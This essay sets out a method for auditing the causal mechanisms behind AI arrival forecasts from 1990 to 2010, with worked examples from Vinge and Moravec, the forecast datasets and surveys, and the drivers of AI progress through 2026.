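# Auditing the causal models behind AI forecasts made between 1990 and 2010

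## What the forecasts of 1990 to 2010 claimed, and what an audit checks

Between 1990 and 2010, a small number of researchers and futurists forecast human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do a person's intellectual work. They usually gave a date, and many also explained what would lead to such a machine. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI to come from computers as powerful as the brain. Others expected it to come from brain scanning, huge collections of hand-written facts, or programs that learn.

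A forecast's causal model is the chain of causes by which the forecaster expected AI to arrive. An auditor splits this chain into checkable claims, compares each claim with the historical record, and grades it on its own. The auditor grades the forecast's date separately. Sceptics had causal models too, since anyone who argues that AI will not come soon has some obstacle in mind, and an auditor should grade that obstacle by the same rules.

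### AI in 1990

Most AI in 1990 was symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules and a program reasons over them. Its commercial product was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions using rules that engineers draw from interviews. The best-known one, XCON, turned customer orders at the computer maker DEC into manufacturing configurations. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, XCON started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that it and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its expert systems. Few other companies could sustain that effort, and the market was collapsing.

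Neural networks were the smaller rival approach. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has an adjustable number, called a parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A computer trains the network, without hand-written rules, by showing it examples and adjusting the parameters to bring its answers closer to the right ones. Running the network means using the trained parameters on new cases.

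One of the leading networks of the time read handwritten digits from US zip codes. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained its 2,578 independent parameters on 9,840 images. The 30 passes through the set took about three days on a workstation. The trained network then ran on a personal computer with an added signal-processing chip and read 10 to 12 digits a second. It misread 3.4% of the test images. Developers still separate training from running. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how they train very large networks on human-written text, refine them in several further stages, and then freeze the parameters.

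The main AI textbooks of the 1980s covered only symbolic methods. In one of them, Elaine Rich dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences.

Few AI researchers would name a date for human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for many old predictions, found that experts had mostly stopped discussing it as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, in part because they remembered how badly the field's early promises had turned out. The excitement of the 1980s was about narrow, saleable programs. A search for published individual forecasts found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power towards an estimate of the brain's. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 1991, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more" (reprinted in *Between the Booms*,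 Communications of the ACM).

The dates that appeared in the following years came largely from a circle of futurists who talked to one another on mailing lists. Muehlhauser assigned 18 of the 65 forecasts in the best-known collection to this group. The people who assembled the collection had ties to the same circle and may have missed forecasts from elsewhere; Muehlhauser found several that it lacked. Agreement among forecasts from this period is therefore weak evidence, because the forecasters had often read each other's work.

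### AI in 2010

Twenty years later the field had changed its methods and, to a surprising degree, its name. Researchers had turned to statistical learning, in which a program estimates probabilities from many examples. Language processing changed first. An IBM group had trained speech recognition on text that included 100 million words of legal documents from the company's antitrust defence, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in the automatic analysis of sentences. Researchers often preferred to call this work machine learning or pattern recognition. By 2010 writers in English mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak, and the rate was still falling.

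Neural networks were still marginal in 2010, but their revival had begun under the name of deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of units. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton, who led the revival, took two graduate students to Microsoft for a summer project on speech. Within months they matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. In 2012 AlexNet, a network Hinton built with two students, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and a wave of investment followed. A forecaster writing in 2010 could in principle have known about the speech project, but not about AlexNet. An auditor has to check such dates to avoid blaming forecasters for missing results that did not yet exist.

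### The parts of a causal model

A complete causal model has five parts.

- The driver is the input whose growth is supposed to bring AI about, such as computing power or knowledge of the brain.
- The growth rate is how fast the driver increases.
- The threshold is the amount of the driver that the forecaster thinks is enough.
- The conversion step turns the driver into capability. A sufficiently fast computer does nothing clever until someone writes or trains a program for it.
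- The delay is the time between reaching the threshold and having a working machine.

Each part yields one or more links, meaning single checkable steps such as "hardware of this power will cost $1,000 by 2030". Where the driver doubles at regular intervals, the parts combine into a simple formula:

arrival year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting level) + delay

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the starting level and the threshold. With a doubling time of two years, a threshold ten times too low makes the forecast about seven years early, and a threshold a thousand times too low makes it about twenty years early. Errors of that size are quite possible. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that estimates of the brain's computing capacity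 differ by orders of magnitude depending on what one measures and how. An error in the doubling time instead lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion.

The formula leaves out the conversion step. Anyone who uses the formula assumes that the step will work. If it doesn't, adjusting the numbers won't fix the forecast.

For computing power, forecasters usually took the growth rate from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Many people also use the name loosely for the falling price of computing, a related but separate trend. The older forecasts express computing power in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, while newer work counts FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. MIPS always measures speed, but FLOP can describe either a speed, as operations per second, or a total, such as all the operations used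 to train a network. The signal-processing chip in the zip-code reader could multiply and add 12.5 million times a second at its peak, or 25 million FLOP per second. That figure describes running the network and excludes the three days of training on a different machine. Someone who compares a 1990s estimate of the speed needed to run a mind with the total operations a developer now uses to train one is likewise comparing running with training.

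### How a date and a mechanism come apart

Suppose in 1995 a linguist and an engineer each forecast when a machine will translate newspapers as well as a professional translator. The linguist expects hand-written grammar rules to make this possible. Her colleagues write 2,000 rules a year and she thinks 52,000 will be enough, so she forecasts 2021. The engineer expects success to come from programs that learn from translated text. The largest collection of such text holds 100 million words and doubles every two years. He thinks 256 times as much will be enough, which would take eight doublings, or sixteen years, so he forecasts 2011.

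Suppose the machine arrives in 2021, having learned from text. The linguist got the year exactly right, but her driver had nothing to do with it, because her colleagues had given up on their rules years earlier. The engineer's forecast was ten years too early because the task took 8,192 times the original amount of text, five doublings more than he allowed. His threshold was wrong, but his driver, growth rate and conversion step were all right.

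Anyone who scores only the dates will ask the linguist for the next forecast, such as when machines will translate legal contracts, and she will count rules again. The engineer can correct his threshold and make a new forecast, though he may still be wrong, since contracts might need something that more text doesn't supply.

Real cases are harder to grade, partly because forecasters did not always say exactly what they meant. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of the day, pointing to the ambiguity of language and to how much people rely on context. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons, but went too far in concluding that digital computers were near their limit. Muehlhauser reads that conclusion more charitably, taking "digital computers"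 as loose wording for computers programmed by symbolic methods. If he is right, the later success of learning programs on digital machines does not count against Dreyfus. Because the grade depends on how the text is read, an auditor has to settle the reading before looking at the outcome.

### Causal models, trends and hunches

Many numerical forecasts have no causal model. Armstrong and colleagues call a model causal if it derives the outcome from facts about the situation, so that different facts would have produced a different outcome. A bare trend extrapolation just extends a line that has been rising, and Moore's law is their example of one that worked very well. A current example is the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take human professionals. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months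 from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster can extend that trend to week-long projects without any view on why it rises.

Such an extrapolation may well predict better than a causal model full of doubtful parts. But it includes no causes that an observer could watch for signs that it is about to stop working.

A hunch is a date that comes from the forecaster's judgement alone. An experienced researcher's hunch may deserve some respect, but there is nothing in it to check until the date passes. Some forecasts that look more rigorous also contain hunches. Armstrong and colleagues describe an expert who says that AI will come when computers reach a certain power, then uses Moore's law to calculate the year. The growth rate is well supported by evidence, but the claim that this much power is enough still comes from the expert's judgement.

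They draw a related distinction between grind and insight. Grind is work that people can expect to finish by adding effort and resources, and managers can often predict it fairly well. Insight needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Their 2014 example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture that mathematicians had studied heavily but not settled, and they saw no good way to forecast when it would be solved. Forecasts from Moore's law mostly treat AI as grind, which is a claim about the conversion step that needs its own argument.

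### Why the mechanism matters more than the date

The old dates are poor guides even as a group. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would arrive. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts. More than a third of all the predictions put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. With so wide a spread, a date that turns out right may be luck, and it can't be reused for another forecast.

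Forecasters still use these arguments. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the most influential forecasting model of recent years, compares available computing power with estimates based on the brain, much as Moravec did. It gave a median of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues cite later analyses that put newer trend data into models of this family and got about 2030. The type of argument stayed the same despite the two-decade change in date, so the record of older forecasts that used it can help readers judge how far to trust it.

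It also helps to separate a mechanism from the person who proposed it, as the case of the futurist Ray Kurzweil shows. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The volunteers rated the statements true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments, which the researchers found impressive for such specific claims. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues advise paying more attention to his model of steady exponential growth in computing than to his own judgement. This seems fair as far as it goes, but the statements were about the technology of 2009. Checking them tests whether computing power kept growing and what people did with it, but not his threshold for human-level AI.

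An auditor can establish whether a mechanism transfers, meaning that its links still hold in the years after the forecast, and which link broke if it does not. But the next advance may come from somewhere else entirely, which limits what we can learn from old mechanisms. No audit can remove this limit, because *From AGI to ASI* treats true paradigm shifts as nearly impossible to forecast.

### Six kinds of mechanism

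Forecasters of the period relied on six main kinds of mechanism:

- Computing power: AI arrives once hardware comparable to the brain is cheap enough for researchers to use.
- The brain: neuroscientists work out the principles of intelligence, or engineers skip the principles through whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and simulating its parts on a computer.
- Hand-built knowledge: people write down enough facts and rules for a symbolic program to reason about the everyday world.
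- Molecular nanotechnology: programmable molecular machines build objects atom by atom, and with them the computers or brain scanners that AI requires.
- Self-improving programs: an AI improves its own design, the improved version does so again, and ability climbs quickly from a modest start.
- Learning from data: programs gain their abilities by training on ever larger collections of examples.

A single forecast often combines several of these. Whole brain emulation, for instance, needs both very fast computers and good scanners, so it can fail if either is inadequate.

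## Choosing the forecasts and reconstructing their mechanisms

An auditor must choose which forecasts to examine and then work out what each forecaster claimed. Both steps are difficult because existing collections of AI forecasts over-represent certain kinds of forecasters, and readers still disagree about what some of the best-known texts predicted.

### The main collection of forecasts

Most studies of old AI forecasts draw on the same collection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the online literature. They gathered 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, including 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Armstrong and colleagues took their figures from those 95.

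One of their findings was a mistake. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reported that experts' dates looked like non-experts' dates, and the 2014 paper repeated this with spreads of 26 and 27 years. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date. Its 62 entries for "expert authority" seem to mix experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who relied on experts. Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala accepted the correction in a 2016 post of the same name and blamed a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data. The two nearly equal spreads are therefore not evidence about experts, although the dates as a whole are still widely scattered.

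Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping them by the forecaster's field. Here "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
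| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the differences between groups are large enough to matter when selecting forecasts. A collection with many forecasts from AGI researchers and futurists will look more optimistic than one with many from ordinary AI researchers.

The forecasting project AI Impacts later cleaned up the collection and described the changes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Its staff removed duplicates, survey averages, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years. They also added predictions that the search had missed, and ended with 65. In this version, the median AGI researcher writing since 2000 expected AI by 2033, and the median for other AI researchers was 2051.

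Muehlhauser sorted these 65 forecasts into four categories. His published counts are 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from the 1990s futurist circle, 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75, not 65. The 29 is probably a slip for 19, because he also says that the first three categories make up about 70% of the collection, and their 46 forecasts are about 70% of 65.

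If so, the collection is thin for 1990 to 2010, with at most 37 forecasts. The earliest scientists wrote before 1971, and Kruel's interviews came after 2010. About half of these remaining forecasts come from the futurist circle, so an audit based only on this list would largely cover one group of acquaintances.

### Surveys of the period

Surveys reach people who would never publish a forecast, but none exists for the 1990s. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the question between those of 1972 and 2005.

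Dartmouth College held the AI@50 conference in July 2006, partly to celebrate AI's founding workshop there and partly to project the field's future (Moor 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). In an informal poll of attendees on when computers would "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", 41% of the answers were "more than 50 years" and another 41% were "never". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* lists reasons for caution in reading this as strong scepticism. Nobody knows how many people answered, many may have been students, and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness.

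Participants at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in March 2009, gave very different answers. For *How Long Till Human-Level AI*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) questioned 21 of them, 17 of whom were doing AI research. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median dates for a machine passing the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be taken for a human, were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

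The AGI-09 survey is more useful than most because it also asked about causes. When participants were asked to suppose that the field received $100 billion a year, their forecast dates moved by only a few years. (A typo turned the sum into $1 billion on some forms.) Many participants thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and some expected so much money to slow the work down. No single technical approach won strong support, though probability theory did best, and most participants favoured combining several methods. An auditor can therefore compare what happened later with the group's rough causal model, in which progress depended mainly on ideas and money helped only a little.

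Two other polls show how much the forecasts depend on who is asked. In 2007 the entrepreneur Bruce Klein collected 888 answers online, and most expected human-level AI within fifty years. In January 2011, just after the period, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled people at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence and found a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI.

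AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. People with exciting views are probably more likely to publish them. The same problem affects current reviews. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it checked had overestimated progress, but warned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot of it.

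### Rules for including a forecast

A few rules can keep the auditor from choosing forecasts because they are famous or turned out to be wrong, though the auditor still can't recover forecasts that nobody wrote down.

- Fix the years first, and admit an older text only if forecasts from the period depend on it. Moravec's 1988 book qualifies. Vinge took his hardware trend from it, and Moravec repeated its estimate of the brain's power in a paper of the early 1990s.
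- Require a mechanism. A text has to name a driver, or an obstacle, and say how it bears on AI. Bare dates can go into a separate count.
- Search by field as well as by name. Conference proceedings, textbooks and grant proposals contain forecasts by people who never joined a futurist mailing list.
- For each mechanism, look for someone who thought it would fail.
- Treat each text as a separate forecast, but don't count repetitions of the same argument as extra evidence.
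- Keep a list of rejected texts with the reasons, as AI Impacts did for its deleted entries, so that others can check the choice.

The fifth rule matters because forecasters change their minds, and blending their predictions from different years can produce a forecast they never made. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec argued that computers were a million times too weak and that a determined effort could close the gap in ten years. In his 1988 book, he expected human-level machines in about forty years. *Rise of the Robots*, his 1999 article, predicted them by 2040.

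It also helps if one person selects the texts and another grades them. Where that isn't possible, Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the effect of a forecaster's reputation by imagining that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, wrote the prediction, and checking whether it seems less convincing.

### From a text to a list of links

Reconstruction starts from the forecast as first published. People misremember their own predictions once they know what happened, and their later explanations tend to make the forecast look better than the original text does. Armstrong and colleagues therefore set aside Dreyfus's later statement that he had never called AI achievements impossible. An auditor can use later remarks to clarify a vague term, but not to add or remove claims.

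The next task is to turn the argument into claims that someone could check. At this stage, sceptical arguments often turn out to claim less than they first seemed to. In 2009 the computer scientist Bruce Edmonds argued from mathematical results that no intelligence can beat all others in every possible circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this still allows for a machine that beats people in every situation people ever meet, although it seems at first to rule out AI. The auditor has to look for the most reasonable checkable version of a claim, without weakening an argument he dislikes or strengthening one he likes.

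Each claim then becomes a link, and each link has a role:

- A link is necessary if the forecast fails without it.
- It is sufficient if it would bring AI about on its own.
- It is merely helpful if it would speed things up, but AI could arrive without it.

How much a link's failure matters depends on whether the link is necessary or only helpful. If a forecast has five necessary links, each independent of the others and 80% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The forecast is then more likely to be wrong than right, even if the forecaster had good reasons for each step. When a helpful link fails, the forecast may still come true, but later.

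Most arguments also have steps that the author never states. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that machines could not match minds, because a consistent formal system cannot prove a certain true statement about itself, but a person can see that it is true. Armstrong and colleagues found that this argument implicitly assumes a working program resembles a perfect logician who knows everything its rules imply. Real programs, like real people, don't know everything that follows from their rules. Once the assumption is listed, a supporter and a critic of Lucas can argue about it directly.

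The places to look depend on how the forecaster reached the prediction. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish six methods, and many forecasters combine several.

| Method | One of their examples | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Kurzweil's law that technological change speeds itself up | Whether each cause had the stated effect |
| Non-causal model | Moore's law | Whether the trend continued, and what kept it going |
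| Outside view | Expecting AI to grow exponentially because other parts of computing did | Whether the grouped cases belong together |
| Philosophical argument | Searle's claim that a program manipulates symbols without understanding them | Any practical prediction behind the argument |
| Expert judgement | The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop | The expert's record, and whether experts get feedback on such questions |
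| Non-expert judgement | Dreyfus's 1965 critique | The argument alone |

They also sort predictions by what they assert: a date, a conditional scenario, a plan that would work if someone tried it, or a general problem facing the field. The last two need care. If nobody tried a plan, for example, we can't tell from later events whether it would have worked.

Trends have no stated causes to inspect, so for these Armstrong and colleagues propose a "counterfactual resiliency check". The auditor imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the model would still have held. Armstrong and colleagues apply the check to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions and uses their timing to predict the next one. But industry might have come much later if Europe had lacked large coal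 reserves. Either the timing of the series depends on such accidents, or the usual account of history is wrong. Moore's law is more resilient, since it's hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it in a surviving technological society. It may still depend on an unstated condition, a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

The check's results depend on what the auditor already believes about history. Two auditors may disagree about what would have happened without coal, for example, so the check is better at finding assumptions than at refuting models.

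### Effort, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

An auditor should also note which links needed only hard work ("grind") and which needed insight. Armstrong and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis as their example of insight, and it was still open when they wrote in 2014. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026.

The proof doesn't show that anyone in 2014 could have predicted when it would come, so Armstrong and colleagues' warning about forecasting insight still holds. But the proof does weaken the contrast between insight and resources. If a machine can come up with new mathematical ideas, and people can pay for more machine time, then money can buy at least some insight. Armstrong and colleagues had already called the distinction a matter of degree, and it now seems to depend on the available tools as well.

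An auditor should classify a link by the tools that the forecaster could count on. A forecaster who wrote in 1993 that programmers would find the right software was relying on human insight. The auditor shouldn't reclassify that link as routine work because of what AI can do in 2026, since those abilities are part of what the forecaster had to explain. The exception is when the forecaster expected AI to supply the ideas for better AI. The auditor can then check directly whether it did.

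Forecasters today have a better case for treating the remaining ideas as a matter of effort, but one theorem isn't enough to establish that. Mathematicians had stated the problem precisely long ago, and a proof is either valid or not. Many open questions in AI research lack such a clear test of success.

### Vinge's forecast of 1993

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is a good worked example because it is short and gives both a mechanism and signs that the forecast is failing. Vinge wrote it for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence, a higher bar than human-level AI, and used "singularity" for the point when its arrival would make existing models of the future useless.

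He named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Interfaces might tie people so closely to computers that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his date mainly on the hardware trend.

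The AI route breaks down into these links:

| Link | Role | Support in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keeps improving as it has for decades | Necessary | The past trend, citing Moravec's 1988 book |
| Hardware becomes substantially more powerful than a brain | Necessary, unless a very slow mind counts | Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years |
| Developers find the software after many false starts | Necessary | Vinge's own judgement |
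| A machine can be intelligent at all | Necessary | General agreement at a 1992 workshop; he cites contrary arguments by Penrose and Searle |
| Human-equivalent machines soon lead to better ones | Necessary | Little argument; he sees "little doubt" |
| No government or custom stops the work | Necessary | The competitive advantage of every advance in automation |
| Networks and interfaces improve | Helpful | Expected exchange of results between the fields |

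No link in the table is sufficient. On AI, Vinge says that devising the software will probably be tricky, so self-aware machines will come only after hardware is much more powerful than the brain. This adds a delay to the formula for the arrival year, but he gave no length for it. He is sometimes remembered as thinking that fast computers would simply become intelligent, and one sentence about networks waking up encourages that reading.

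Counting from the 1992 workshop, Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years puts computers as powerful as the brain between 2002 and 2032. If "substantially more powerful" means ten times as powerful, and power doubles every two years, the hardware Vinge requires arrives almost seven years later, between about 2009 and 2039. The search for software still has to follow. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The AI route fits this window only if the hardware arrives in the earlier part of its range and the software doesn't take long, and he states neither condition.

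The threshold was even less certain than that range suggests. Vinge reports that a minority at the workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority thought single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the smaller gap takes 20 years and the larger one 66, so the first group would expect computers to match the brain by 2012 and the second perhaps not until 2058.

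Vinge took the second possibility seriously and described it. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have very powerful machines that never "woke up". In his account, the hardware trend depends in part on progress in automating design, a link that is easy to miss.

Vinge also thought that having several routes was a reason for confidence. This is sound only if the routes can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four routes has a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Now suppose that three of them need the hardware trend to continue, that there is a 50% chance it will, and that each of the three has a 60% chance of success if it does. Each route still has a 30% chance,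 but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 63%. Since Vinge says that three routes rest largely on hardware, the second calculation is closer to his model.

The essay gives two possible deadlines. Its abstract says the technological means will exist "within thirty years", or by 2023. The body gives a window of 2005 to 2030, expressly to remove ambiguity. *Boys Who Cried AI*, an anonymous website that tracks failed predictions, uses 2023 and marks the forecast as wrong. The window is the more careful statement, and it has not yet ended.

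Seventeen years later, Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same dates but changed the routes. The list no longer had a separate entry for improving the brain biologically, and it gained one called "Digital Gaia", which covered tiny networked sensors and processors spread through the environment. An auditor should record the 2010 notes as a separate forecast, because success through Digital Gaia would not confirm the earlier list, which did not include it.

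Neither text makes clear whose hardware has to match the brain, which could be the world's largest supercomputer or the computer on an ordinary researcher's desk. In Moravec's case, people have long disputed this question.

### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Moravec's *Mind Children* estimates the computing power of the brain from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job scientists understood best. He worked out how much computing a robot vision program would need to do the same job, then scaled up to the whole brain and got ten trillion operations per second. He also plotted the falling price of computing to estimate when machines of that power would exist.

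*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with an invented conversation in which Moravec presents this book and predicts strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses that prediction's supposed failure to argue against later forecasts that compare computers with the brain. He grants that the hardware part was nearly right, and dates the first supercomputer of the required power to 2008.

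Other AI researchers objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Paul Christiano said the 2010 date was probably a misreading. He quoted the book's prediction that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. That prediction is about hardware, and Christiano took the surrounding text to predict major effects from AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo passed on a report that one section has the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. He skimmed the book himself and found a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, but no more precise date.

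Two sources outside the comment thread also suggest that the 2010 reading is wrong. A Kirkus review of Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), published the same year, quotes the book's opening, in which Moravec expects robots with human intelligence to be "common within fifty years". A research library's description of the book also gives forty years for human equivalence. The 2010 reading needs the extra assumption that AI arrives as soon as any supercomputer matches the brain, and nobody in the dispute has produced a passage where Moravec says so.

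One could defend Yudkowsky's reading by arguing that the link follows from the rest of the model. If computing power is the obstacle, it disappears in 2010 for anyone with $10 million. Moravec explained why he did not think that way in a 1998 exchange with Hanson on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He pointed out that there had been only a handful of supercomputers and that weapons laboratories and codebreakers had most of them. On this view, the date depends on what ordinary researchers can afford. This makes sense of the forty-year figure, but the explanation came ten years after the book, so under the rule about original texts it can't settle how to read the book.

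Moravec's recollections show why the rule is needed. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) says he predicted in the earlier book that $10,000 personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls predicting a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. The sentence Christiano quoted gives a price of $1,000. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a tenfold difference in price equals almost seven years, so an auditor who relied on Moravec's memory would test the wrong link.

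The tracker *Boys Who Cried AI* lists the 2010 date as a failed prediction, and an essay reproduced in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Hans Moravec* repeats the date as fact, following Yudkowsky. Anyone who grades the forecast against that date will conclude that the hardware came on time but AI did not follow. On the better-supported reading, the forecast dates are 2028 for human equivalence and 2030 for cheap hardware, and neither has passed.

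Yudkowsky's main criticism applies whatever the date, though. He argues that the arrival of AI depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec's graphs cover only the first. Moving the forecast from 2010 to 2028 leaves the other two as uncertain as before, unless Moravec can show that cheap computing also produces the knowledge.

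## Establishing what drove AI progress from 2010 to 2026

Before grading any forecast, an auditor should record what drove AI progress from 2010 to 2026. Otherwise, graders may credit the cause they already favor, such as cheaper chips if they admire Moravec or more data if they admire statistical learning. Computing power, data and spending all grew enormously, and researchers also found better methods. The record should give a figure for each input, and a range where researchers disagree.

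### Computing power and money

The research group Epoch AI found that training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. In September 2010, researchers at Johns Hopkins University trained a language model with about 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run on record by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly ten billion times as much.

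Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this growth. If the price of computing had halved every two years, a fixed budget would have bought about 180 times as much computing after fifteen years. Most of the rest came from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar (3.5 × 1.49) gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth, though the figures cover different years. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that product.

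The money went mainly into larger clusters of chips. For the years since 2018, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that longer training runs and better chips contributed less than larger clusters did. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a less regular trend than talk of Moore's law suggests.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These sums also cover running models for customers, so they aren't the cost of a single training run. But the increase shows why a forecast based only on falling prices leaves out most of the growth in training compute.

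### Network designs and scaling laws

Two changes in the design of neural networks mattered most. The first was the deep convolutional network, which succeeded in 2012 with AlexNet. A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer parameters than a network that treats each position separately. The zip-code reader of 1990 already worked this way. AlexNet had more layers, and its developers used graphics chips to train it on over a million photographs. Its success owed as much to data and hardware as to new ideas.

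The second change was the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Many earlier language networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. A transformer compares the words of a passage with one another directly. During training it can process a whole passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Researchers designed both kinds of network without needing a map of the brain.

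In 2020 a group at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, published scaling laws for transformers. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a network's error to the resources used to train it. In its simplest form:

loss = floor + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. C is training compute, a and b are constants, and the floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured b at about 0.093 for small transformers. With that value, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the loss above the floor. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute, so developers need exponential growth in compute to keep improving at a steady rate.

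Developers must also divide compute between a larger network and more training text. The 2020 scaling laws favoured larger networks. In 2022, the DeepMind researchers who built the Chinchilla model found that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion.

Scaling laws relate compute to measured loss, which supplies part of the conversion step that Moravec and Vinge had to assume. But the formula doesn't specify what loss corresponds to human-level AI.

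### Training data

The IBM speech group's 100 million words of legal text were a large collection around 1990. In 2019, the open collection OpenWebText held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, open collections drew on copies of much of the web, and their makers used programs trained to pick out pages likely to improve a model. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) points out that most of these newer collections are selections from the same web archive. Better selection can therefore improve training data only up to a limit, after which developers need new sources.

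One new source of training data is synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Developers also pay people for examples and corrections. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) estimates that the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from work for large AI developers.

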